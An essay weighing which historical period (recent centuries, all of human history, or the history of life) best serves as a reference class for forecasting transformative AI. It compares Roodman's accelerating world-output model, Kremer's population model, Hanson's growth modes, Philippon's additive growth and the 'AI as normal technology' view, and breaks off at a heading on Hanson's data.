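# Forecasting transformative intelligence from past trends: which stretch of history is the right reference class?

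## The question, and how the period chosen changes the forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters have no earlier case of it to study, so many extend a long-running trend in economic output, population or the complexity of living things to predict when it will arrive or how quickly life will change afterwards. The forecast depends heavily on where the trend begins.

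The sharpest contrast is between human history and the history of life as a whole. Over roughly the last hundred thousand years, human brains changed little while knowledge and tools accumulated. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes all the technology of known history to "essentially constant human brain architectures". He allows that humans may have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but denies that this came close to changing the brain's basic design. He doesn't argue for this claim, though it is hard to dispute when stated this broadly.

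The kind of process that produces change has itself changed several times over about four billion years of life. *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and the essays around it give one account of how. Before the first replicator, the first chemical pattern to copy itself, nothing accumulated. For example, a star that burned longer did not make the next star burn longer. Then natural selection began to preserve what worked, and cells, DNA and sex made selection more effective. Animal brains could learn, but what a cat learns is lost when the cat dies. Humans passed on what they learned through language and later writing.

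Human history shows what minds of one fixed kind can do when they build on each other's work, and the history of life shows what happened when a new kind of process took over. AI might be one more human tool or a new process in the history of life. A forecaster who picks one of these periods has often partly assumed which it will be.

### The terms

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google." The reference class is startups, of which there may be millions, and the vast majority never became anything like Google. The base rate is therefore near zero, and the founder needs good evidence to justify a higher estimate.

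A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases and leaves aside the details of the case at hand. One who takes the inside view reasons from those details and their causes. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to name a date that is much too early. The date they finished last year is a better guide. Yudkowsky reports that subjects who pictured where and how they would shop became more optimistic and less accurate.

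A generating process is the set of causes that produces a trend. The date someone finished their Christmas shopping last year predicts this year's date because much the same person, shops and habits produce both. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) gives an example where the causes differ. Someone who has always finished shopping one day before Christmas therefore expects to finish writing a textbook one day before its deadline. The opposing speaker replies that this sounds foolish only because we already know how late textbooks run. That reply is partly right, since a person who had never heard of a textbook being written might have had nothing better to go on.

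Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. A program that fills in tax forms would not count, because it saves people time without changing the world.

### Three shapes of growth

Extending a trend also requires guessing its shape. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate, so its doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double) stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises with the quantity, as if the bank raised the interest rate whenever the balance went up. In the table, all three start at 100 with an initial growth rate of 2 percent a year, and the hyperbolic growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity.

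| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 |
| 49 | 198 | 264 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | no finite value |

The columns differ by about 1 percent after five years, which a small measurement error would hide, but by a large amount after forty. The hyperbolic quantity takes 25 years to double, then twelve and a half, then a little over six. These doubling times add up to 50 years, at which point the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so something must interrupt the growth before then.

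Economists still argue about which column fits modern data. Growth theory normally assumes that total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by addition, as in the linear column. A long record helps because the shapes are hard to tell apart until a quantity has multiplied. But economists disagree even about modern productivity, so nobody should be very confident about the shape of growth among Stone Age hunters.

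### How fast will the world be changing in 2100?

The doubling time of gross world product, the estimated value of everything people produce in a year, is one rough measure of the speed of change. Gross world product last doubled between 2000 and 2019.

That figure comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), which also gives a forecast based on the last 200 years. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Some countries have grown faster, but that looks like catching up, as it proved to be in Japan. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing to 0.7 percent a year by 2100. Together, these figures imply that world output will grow by 2.5 percent a year or less. At 2.5 percent, which is slower than at the start of this century, output would double every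 28 years, and the economy in 2100 would be about six times the size of today's.

Roodman calls this the inside view because it relies on specifics such as birth rates and catch-up growth. Someone else could just as easily call it an outside view with the recent past as its reference class. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" therefore do not correspond neatly to short and long windows.

The forecast is very different if the data start 12,000 years ago. Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, with allowance for random shocks, to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, so it gives no value for 2100. Roodman takes this as a sign of instability. Output might increase enormously, most likely because of AI, or the human system might collapse if growth ruins something it depends on, such as natural resources.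 Karnofsky, who uses "explosive" for growth above 30 percent a year (a doubling in under three years), also warns against putting too much weight on the projection. He thinks it mainly weakens the objection that the world never changes that fast.

A window of two million years includes the hunter-gatherer era. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides this period into a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson gave rounded doubling times of a quarter of a million years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. If another similar jump follows, he expects output to double every week to month. The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, and by that standard the next jump is already overdue. Comparison with an era before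 hunting, in which animal brains grew, puts the jump at around 2075. Either way, the economy of 2100 would probably be doubling many times a year.

No single data series covers the whole history of life, because economic measures such as gross product don't apply to bacteria. Yudkowsky proposes considering how much complex order appears per unit of time, and sees two breaks, at the origin of life and at the arrival of human intelligence. Human intelligence creates such order far faster than evolution does. A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

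The forecast for 2100 depends on how one uses the record. One approach is to count past breaks: two in some forty million centuries give a base rate of one in twenty million per century, which is effectively zero. But an observer who did the same calculation fifty thousand years ago would have found it just as reassuring, and farming, cities and computers were still to come. The other approach is to ask what follows if AI is a new kind of process. In that case, the old pace is a poor guide and probably far too slow. This implies faster change but gives no date. In 2008 Yudkowsky was willing to say "Things should speed up here" but not by how much.

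Using a longer period changes the evidence as well as the forecast. The last two centuries provide plenty of annual figures but no example of a jump to a new era of growth after the industrial one. A two-million-year period includes the arrival of both farming and industry, but Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE. It also infers output from population, on the grounds that most people lived close to subsistence.

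### Bad extrapolation from short trends and from long ones

People on every side of this dispute accuse the others of extrapolating badly. Critics of short trends say that such a trend may lie wholly inside one regime, a period in which the same process generates the data throughout. The data then give no information about what happens when the process changes. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers themselves come to run on computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the total never exceeds 36 months, as in the hyperbolic column. Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure, but he does believe that faster engineers would push progress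 above the old trend.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and now consider the first humans. The sceptic guesses that brains might be 50 percent faster than natural selection, and so might take the lead in another eight billion years. This forecast is absurd even though the sceptic has excellent data. One reader replied that the parable makes radical change look possible but not probable, and noted that Yudkowsky freely admitted this. The limit matters because the parable describes one newcomer that broke with the past record and leaves out any that did not.

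A trend can also hold and still mislead. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, is willing to extend the trend in world population to forecast when it will reach 10 billion. But water warming from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit shows no bubbles and no trend towards bubbles, yet it boils at 212. Similarly, in January 2020 COVID-19 cases were few and hospitals were not overflowing; the warning was how fast cases were growing. Tracking the underlying quantity can help, but only if someone knows the threshold at which the change happens. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that steady straight lines often continue for another year or two, but says nobody knows which practical abilities correspond to a given height on an AI graph.

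Long trends face the opposite objection, that they group events with little in common. Hanson's list of past transitions includes the first animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that using the one word "singularity" for all of these and for self-improving AI nearly assumes the conclusion. A reader of *The Outside View’s Domain* compared Hanson's method to forecasting the next Miss World winner's shoe size from the fact that the last four winners had successively smaller sizes. Roodman's curve is open to a similar objection. On its logarithmic scales the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations", and anyone who thinks the two had different causes will wonder what differences the smooth curve hides. Yudkowsky is open to the objection too, since he likened self-improving AI to the dawn of life, a comparison across a wider gap than any of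 Hanson's. He replied that he was comparing only the size of the events, not extending a trend.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that every useful comparison ignores some differences. A hammer and a mask may share a texture, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolbox. A comparison is useful if the shared feature is relevant to the question, and Hanson held that decades of research on innovation and economic growth had found such features. But he was not very certain that the series of growth eras would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it did not, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

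## The case for more of the recent steady growth

Economic records are far better for the last two centuries than for any earlier period. Scholars have to guess output for most of the years behind Roodman's accelerating curve, largely from guesses about population. The last two centuries also had the same kinds of institutions we have now. Companies, universities, courts and banks turned earlier inventions into economic growth, and they will have to do the same for AI.

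The record is also stable. Roodman puts growth in output per person in the United States since 1820 at 1.7 percent a year, which means a doubling about every 41 years and a 29-fold increase over two centuries. In that time Americans got railways, electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Each changed how people lived, but none permanently raised growth far above the old average. Anyone who expects AI to do so has to explain why its effect on growth would differ from that of electricity. Someone who expects steady growth can still think AI very important. Old inventions stop adding to growth once everyone has them, so it may take something as big as AI just to keep the average at 1.7 percent.

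### Growth by addition

Some economists doubt that even this pace will last. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the suggestion that the improvements behind two centuries of growth have become harder to find. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, offers a simpler explanation for the apparent slowdown in American productivity. Total factor productivity has kept growing by a constant amount, so its percentage growth rate has fallen.

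Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 level, however high it has climbed. The table compares this with growth of 2.45 percent a year, compounded.

| Year | Productivity, fixed yearly amount | Its growth rate that year | Productivity, fixed yearly percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 2.63 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 5.71 |
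| 2100 | 4.75 | 0.5% | 40.6 |

To test the idea, Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who know the American figures since 1947. George expects growth by a constant percentage each year, while Daniela expects growth by a constant amount. Both assumptions fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, so only later years can show which forecasts better. Daniela's forecast for 1984 to 2019 stays close to what happened. George's rises well above it, and he is puzzled by what looks to him like a slowdown. Philippon then repeats the exercise year by year with data going back to 1890. George's errors are about a quarter larger than Daniela's when forecasting ten years ahead, and over 40 percent larger at twenty years.

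Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, scored the two models by the probability each gave to the productivity level that occurred ten years later. They started with 90 percent confidence that productivity grows by a constant percentage. American data barely changed that confidence until about the 1970s, then shifted it almost entirely to the model in which productivity grows by a constant amount. Robert Solow's work in the 1950s established the constant-percentage assumption, but he had data only from 1909 to 1949, which could not have shown which model was right.

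The result holds for most of the 23 countries with long records. It also holds for Taiwan and South Korea during their "miracle" decades, but Ireland is an exception and China's record is ambiguous. Jones and colleagues call growth by constant amounts a useful approximation and cannot rule out a slight upward curve.

Output per hour grows faster than productivity in this sense, because a more efficient economy makes it worth buying more machines. People's incomes therefore rise by a larger amount each year, even as the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. On Philippon's figures, American output per hour in 2100 would be about 2.2 times its 2019 level, compared with nearly four times under steady growth of 1.7 percent a year. The best data on the recent past therefore suggest slower growth than forecasters usually infer from that period.

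If growth comes by addition, occasional jumps in the yearly amount explain why output per person grew at a fairly steady percentage for two hundred years. Philippon, who uses British records for the years before 1890, finds one jump between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. A third came in the United States around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. Between jumps, the yearly amount stayed roughly constant. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the American yearly amount more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. Neither of their models could predict this increase, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were much too low.

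The 1.7 percent average depended on those jumps, which makes the recent past look less stable than the average suggests. A forecaster who extends that average to 2100 is assuming at least one more jump, and AI is the obvious candidate. Even so, a jump as large as the one in the 1930s would leave growth far below 30 percent, Karnofsky's threshold for explosive growth. If the yearly increase rose to three and a half times today's level, output per hour would grow by roughly 4 percent a year once investment had caught up, and the percentage would then start falling again.

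Many important inventions produce no lasting jump in growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once everyone had one, output stayed higher but grew no faster than before. They expect longer effects from inventions like the dynamo, which led to many others, and the microscope, which improved research itself. The economist Paul Krugman warns against relying too much on electrification as the precedent. He argues that the boom after the Second World War had no radical new technology behind it, and that the boom information technology brought in the 1990s faded disappointingly early. If Krugman is right, a major invention is neither necessary nor sufficient for faster growth, which makes it harder to use progress in AI to predict when the next jump will come.

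### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent argument for gradual change concerns how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan use "normal" to describe a category that includes electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Researchers must first invent a method, then companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage takes time, and a laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first.

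Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity, and factory owners who installed it saw no great savings. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by trying.

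Safety concerns also slow adoption. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which showed that the doctor already suspected it. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such programs slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could let them learn from millions of real crashes.

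In a slide talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds the example of the internet. Most knowledge work now passes through it, which would have sounded crazy at first, but the change took a few decades and the effect on productivity has been small. Narayanan also recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to keep growing for decades.

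AI seems to be spreading quickly, but how quickly depends on the starting date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT. By that count, Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the first usable product, which for AI is the language model GPT-2, released in 2019. By that count, AI has spread about as fast as the internet, reaching around 40 percent of adults after five or six years. Home computers took 22 years to reach a similar share of households, and electricity took 26.

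Kapoor and Narayanan think such comparisons overstate how quickly people are adopting AI, since computers were expensive and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Those hours matter more for economic growth than the number of people who have tried it.

A stronger objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes systems that, unlike electric motors, could adapt to an organisation, solve the problems of their own deployment and learn on the job. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on adoption lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them.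 Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is plain to see.

That is a good answer where regulators or public bodies cause delays, but a weaker one for ordinary office work. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors, but could hire another clerk without rebuilding anything. If AI systems come to resemble the clerk, the forty-year delay is a poor precedent for many of the jobs they might do.

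Other critics accept the history but question what it can show. In 2026 a commenter on an effective altruism forum agreed that earlier technologies are a fairly good guide to how AI will spread. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all human mental work, but the commenter thought it dubious to conclude from this that AI never will, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it than there ever was for television. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly objects that Kapoor and Narayanan move from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and then to the conclusion that AI is normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains, but that it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too.

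These objections are sound, but they weaken the normal-technology view less than they seem to, because it does not forecast that AI's abilities will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither disappointment with a new model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about their view. The view does depend on limits outside the AI system continuing to hold, however capable the system becomes. The precedents cannot show whether those limits will hold, because people did the adapting in all of them.

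Kapoor and Narayanan's view also covers only the next few decades and may be no guide to 2100. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. They also object to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that no useful reference class exists. They can fairly treat adoption differently, because many technologies have spread and no AI catastrophe has happened. But someone who thinks AI is a new kind of thing will say that its adoption has no precedent either.

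### Beliefs in the coming of a new world

A much cruder argument leads to a similar conclusion. Taw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, placed the "singularity" (the idea that superhuman AI will suddenly transform the world) in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw says this class is huge and that none of the beliefs in it has come true.

This argument has some merit. Many clever people have been sure, based on arguments they found compelling, that the existing order would end in their lifetimes. That is a reason for anyone who finds the case for transformative AI compelling to trust that feeling a little less.

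But taw counted how often predictions of great change came true, and the question is how often great changes happen. Farming transformed the world, and as far as anyone knows nobody predicted it, so the count omits it. The count could also never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Even the success rate of zero is doubtful, since one reader replied that many early industrialists understood quite well that an old way of life was ending.

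The class also groups religious prophecies with forecasts based on a technology that people are already building. Another reader suggested comparing AI with things people once said science would never do, such as building flying machines and turning one element into another. That class includes some famous successes. It is no less convenient for its author than taw's class is for taw, but it shows how much taw's figure of zero depends on the choice of class. Even in a well-chosen class, a long run of failures would justify a low probability but not zero.

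### Why 2 percent growth must end

Steady growth also becomes implausible when extended far enough. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. In ten thousand years, which is less time than people have been farming, it would double about 286 times, multiplying output by roughly 10^86. Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support ten million billion economies the size of today's. People can become richer without using more material, by making better things from what they have, but it is very hard to believe that they could do so on this scale.

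The same calculation works backwards. The world now produces more than $100 trillion a year. If output had always grown by 2 percent a year, the whole world would have produced about two dollars' worth a year 1,600 years ago. Growth at the modern pace must therefore have begun fairly recently, and it must stop at some point, so the period that looks normal to us is short and unusual.

Karnofsky's argument about atoms doesn't establish when steady growth would end. At 2 percent a year, the economy of 2100 would be a little over four times the size of today's, which the argument doesn't rule out, and growth could continue for centuries before it met a physical limit. The argument also doesn't establish what would follow steady growth. Growth might fade, output might collapse, or growth might speed up first and bring the economy to its limits much sooner. Someone who expects an explosion can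 use Karnofsky's arithmetic to show that steady growth is not a safe default, but the arithmetic supports stagnation equally well.

Additive growth mostly avoids the problem. If American productivity kept gaining Philippon's 0.0245 a year for ten thousand years, output per hour would be about 600 times its 2019 level, which is large but not absurd. That calculation assumes the yearly gain never jumps again in that time, though Philippon finds three such jumps in the last four centuries.

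## The case from human history as one accelerating curve

World output doubled in the nineteen years to 2019. Roodman estimates that it grew by only about half in the thousand years after 1 CE. One simple explanation for the speed-up is that the economy grows faster as it gets bigger. If so, the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a pause in the acceleration, which could resume.

### More people, more ideas

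Any number of farmers can copy a plough's design, although only one at a time can use the plough itself. A good idea can therefore raise output everywhere, and discovering it takes no more effort if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. The economist Simon Kuznets (1960) argued in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* that a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries benefit everyone.

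The feedback also works only if extra output leads to extra people. Thomas Malthus had described this process in poor societies, where better harvests let the population grow until income per person falls back to about its old level. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined the two ideas in a mathematical model in which growth can speed up forever without becoming infinite at any particular date. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, changed the equations so that growth can become infinite by a particular date, and tested the result on a million years of population estimates.

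Kremer writes output as A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below one. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds a little less output than the one before. If α is two thirds, 3 percent more people means about 1 percent less output per person.

If technology improves by 1 percent, everyone becomes 1 percent richer, so population grows. Once it has grown by 3 percent, income per person is back where it started. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, or 1/(1−α) times as fast in general.

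Kremer also assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Technology then grows at a rate of g·p, where g is how inventive each person is. Combined with the earlier steps, this means that population grows at a rate of g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to the number of people.

Ideas cross borders, so Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole, or to a region with no outside contact. This is his answer to the objection that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive or the richest. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world.

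### The equation

Kremer's result is one case of a more general equation, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is the size of the population or economy, s scales the growth rate, and B measures how strongly that rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B.

| B | Growth rate after y doubles | Length of each doubling | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | same as the last | no |
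| 0.55 | 1.46 times as high | 0.68 times the last | yes |
| 1 | twice as high | half the last | yes |

Growth is exponential when B is 0 and hyperbolic when B is greater than 0. Kremer's simple model sets B to 1. With smaller positive values, growth accelerates more gently but still reaches infinity in finite time.

The solution is y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B), where y₀ is the starting size and t is the time since then. The expression in brackets falls by sB every year, and y becomes infinite when it reaches zero, at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB). Since s·y₀^B is the starting growth rate, this time equals 1/(B × starting growth rate). This is why the earlier hyperbolic example, with B at 1 and growth starting at 2 percent, reached infinity at year 50.

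When B is 1, a population twice as large doubles in half the time, so about the same number of people live through each doubling. In *Doomsday Revisited* (2022), the physicist Brandon Carter puts that number at roughly ten billion for every doubling since our species appeared. This fits the idea that progress takes a certain amount of human effort, which a larger population supplies sooner.

### Testing the link between population and growth

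If growth is proportional to population, the last column of this table, worked out from Kremer's data, should stay constant.

| Date | Population (millions) | Yearly growth after that date | Yearly growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
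| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

It varies only about sevenfold while population rises more than 24,000-fold. The rows skip some bad centuries, including the fourteenth, when the Black Death shrank the world's population. Kremer estimates B at 1.03 using all the data up to 1980. Stopping in 1960, before population growth began to slow, gives 1.22.

A match like this doesn't prove that people cause the acceleration. Technology may speed up its own growth regardless of population. Kremer points out that if this effect followed a simple rule, it would have to be very strong to fit the old data. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have raised its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened. A more complicated rule, in which the effect weakened recently, could still fit.

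Kremer's better evidence comes from places that lost contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of matching their order by size through luck alone.

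That is impressive for such a simple theory, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. The theory also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer sets the model to match population density in the Old World, it predicts less than a sixth of the density estimated for the Americas.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population stopped following the curve. People can multiply only so fast, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Richer people then have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020, contrary to a half-joking forecast in 1960 that population would become infinite in November 2026.

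This breaks the feedback loop, since extra output no longer produces extra people. Growth can keep accelerating only if extra output leads to new ideas in some other way, such as by funding a larger share of people to do research or machines that can do it.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, follows output instead of population because he thinks it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. He uses a small example to show how investment can drive the acceleration. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation the economy can add four units to each input instead of one, so each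 rises from two to six and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, although people invested in the same way throughout.

The data for the real economy start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each at 1990 prices. That makes a world economy of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman prefers not to start earlier because the figures become even more conjectural and because language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. His preferred series has only 35 usable data points, and the first two are 5,000 years apart.

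A smooth curve leaves out shocks such as plagues and the fall of Rome. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention has the opposite effect. Kremer's statistical method doesn't account for how such shocks build on each other between one data point and the next. Roodman adds a small random push at every instant, so the same model can handle gaps of nine years and 5,000 years. He also hoped that randomness would make it possible but not inevitable for the modeled economy to reach infinite size.

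The model can then simulate history again from 10,000 BCE with different random shocks. In one set of twenty simulations, growth exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^-69, so allowing for randomness did not weaken the conclusion. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but adds that this is worth little by itself.

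The tiny probability means much less than it appears to, because it assumes the model is right, and the model fails one of its own tests. If the model were right, its errors would not come in runs. But when Roodman fits it only to data before each date, output is surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low from 1990 onwards. Roodman's data also decisively reject exponential growth at a single rate since 10,000 BCE. But hardly anyone believes in a single rate, and the test does not rule out a few separate jumps, as in Hanson's account.

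The date is fairly insensitive to changes in the data. Raising or lowering the older figures according to their uncertainty moves it only to 2043 or 2050. Using yearly figures after 1950, or starting a million years ago, gives median dates between 2041 and 2073 and values of B between 0.43 and 0.63. Starting from its first data point, one of the million-year versions gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but it seems more likely that one set of parameter values cannot describe life both before and after language.

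Roodman's B is about half of Kremer's, but Roodman's is for world output and Kremer's is for population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output grew roughly as the square of population from 1 to 1973 CE, so if B is 1 for population, it should be about 0.5 for output. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because Roodman's method, with data up to 2019, gives about 0.56 even for population.

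### Why 2047 and not 2060

The equation gives a later date if one starts from the most recent doubling. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. The most recent took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, so the next three would take 13, about nine and six years. All the remaining doublings together would take about 41 years, so the equation reaches infinity in 2060.

Roodman's median comes earlier because he fits the curve to the whole record, and recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts. The table uses his estimates to compare the curve's growth rate at the start of each period with actual growth.

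| Period | World output at the start | Yearly growth on the fitted curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | $78 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1870 | $741 billion | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1960–1970 | $8.4 trillion | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | $27.1 trillion | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | $53.7 trillion | 6.0% | 3.6% |

In the 1960s the world economy grew at more than twice the curve's rate. Its growth rate then stopped rising, and by the 2010s it was little more than half the curve's.

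At 2019's level of output, the fitted curve grows by about 7 percent a year. A curve with the same B that matched the actual doubling from 2000 to 2019 would be growing by 4.4 percent. Starting from 7 percent, output reaches infinity in about 25 years, and the random shocks delay the median slightly, to 2047. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth roughly doubles immediately. Someone who accepts Roodman's value of B but not that jump should prefer a date around 2060 or later.

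### What an impossible forecast can show

Roodman's equation assumes that new ideas spread instantly, though real ones take time to adopt, and it ignores the limited supply of energy and natural resources. He draws on Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), which treats infinity in a model as a sign that the system is approaching a change of regime, where something the model could safely leave out begins to matter.

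To show how growth could end in collapse, Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy. The resources renewed slowly, and production used them up. The growing stock of resources first brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausted them and output fell to zero. The simulation is a poor forecast of collapse because its people never change their behaviour as resources run out, but it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years without its output going to infinity.

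Roodman also argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In Solow's standard model, growth settles at a steady rate because technology improves by a constant percentage whatever happens in the economy. But richer societies can spend more on research. When Roodman lets output affect technology and labour as well as capital, steady growth almost never occurs. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth could keep economic growth steady. In the United States, however, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at much the same pace.

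This is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay steady. It is weaker evidence that acceleration will return, because two centuries of steady growth in the United States are hard to reconcile with a theory in which steady growth almost never occurs.

New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Using American data from 1930 to 2015, Roodman estimates that each time productivity doubles, a given amount of research spending adds only about an eighth as much to productivity as before. Growth in his model still accelerates, because a larger economy can spend more on research, but much more slowly. Under his formula, these lower returns would make B about 0.15, compared with 0.55 for the whole record. Each doubling would then take 0.9 times as long as the last, and the doublings after 2019 would take about 170 years in total, so the model's output would become infinite around 2190.

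## The case from a series of faster growth modes

The fast growth of the last two centuries could be the latest stretch of one long acceleration, or a new kind of growth that took over from an older kind. *A note on historical economic growth* describes both possibilities and names Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* as the main attempt to explore the second. Hanson calls each long, steady era in his account a growth mode.

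This account fits the recent past better than Roodman's curve does. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures. Such steady growth is normal within a growth mode but hard to explain if growth follows a smooth accelerating curve.

### The data

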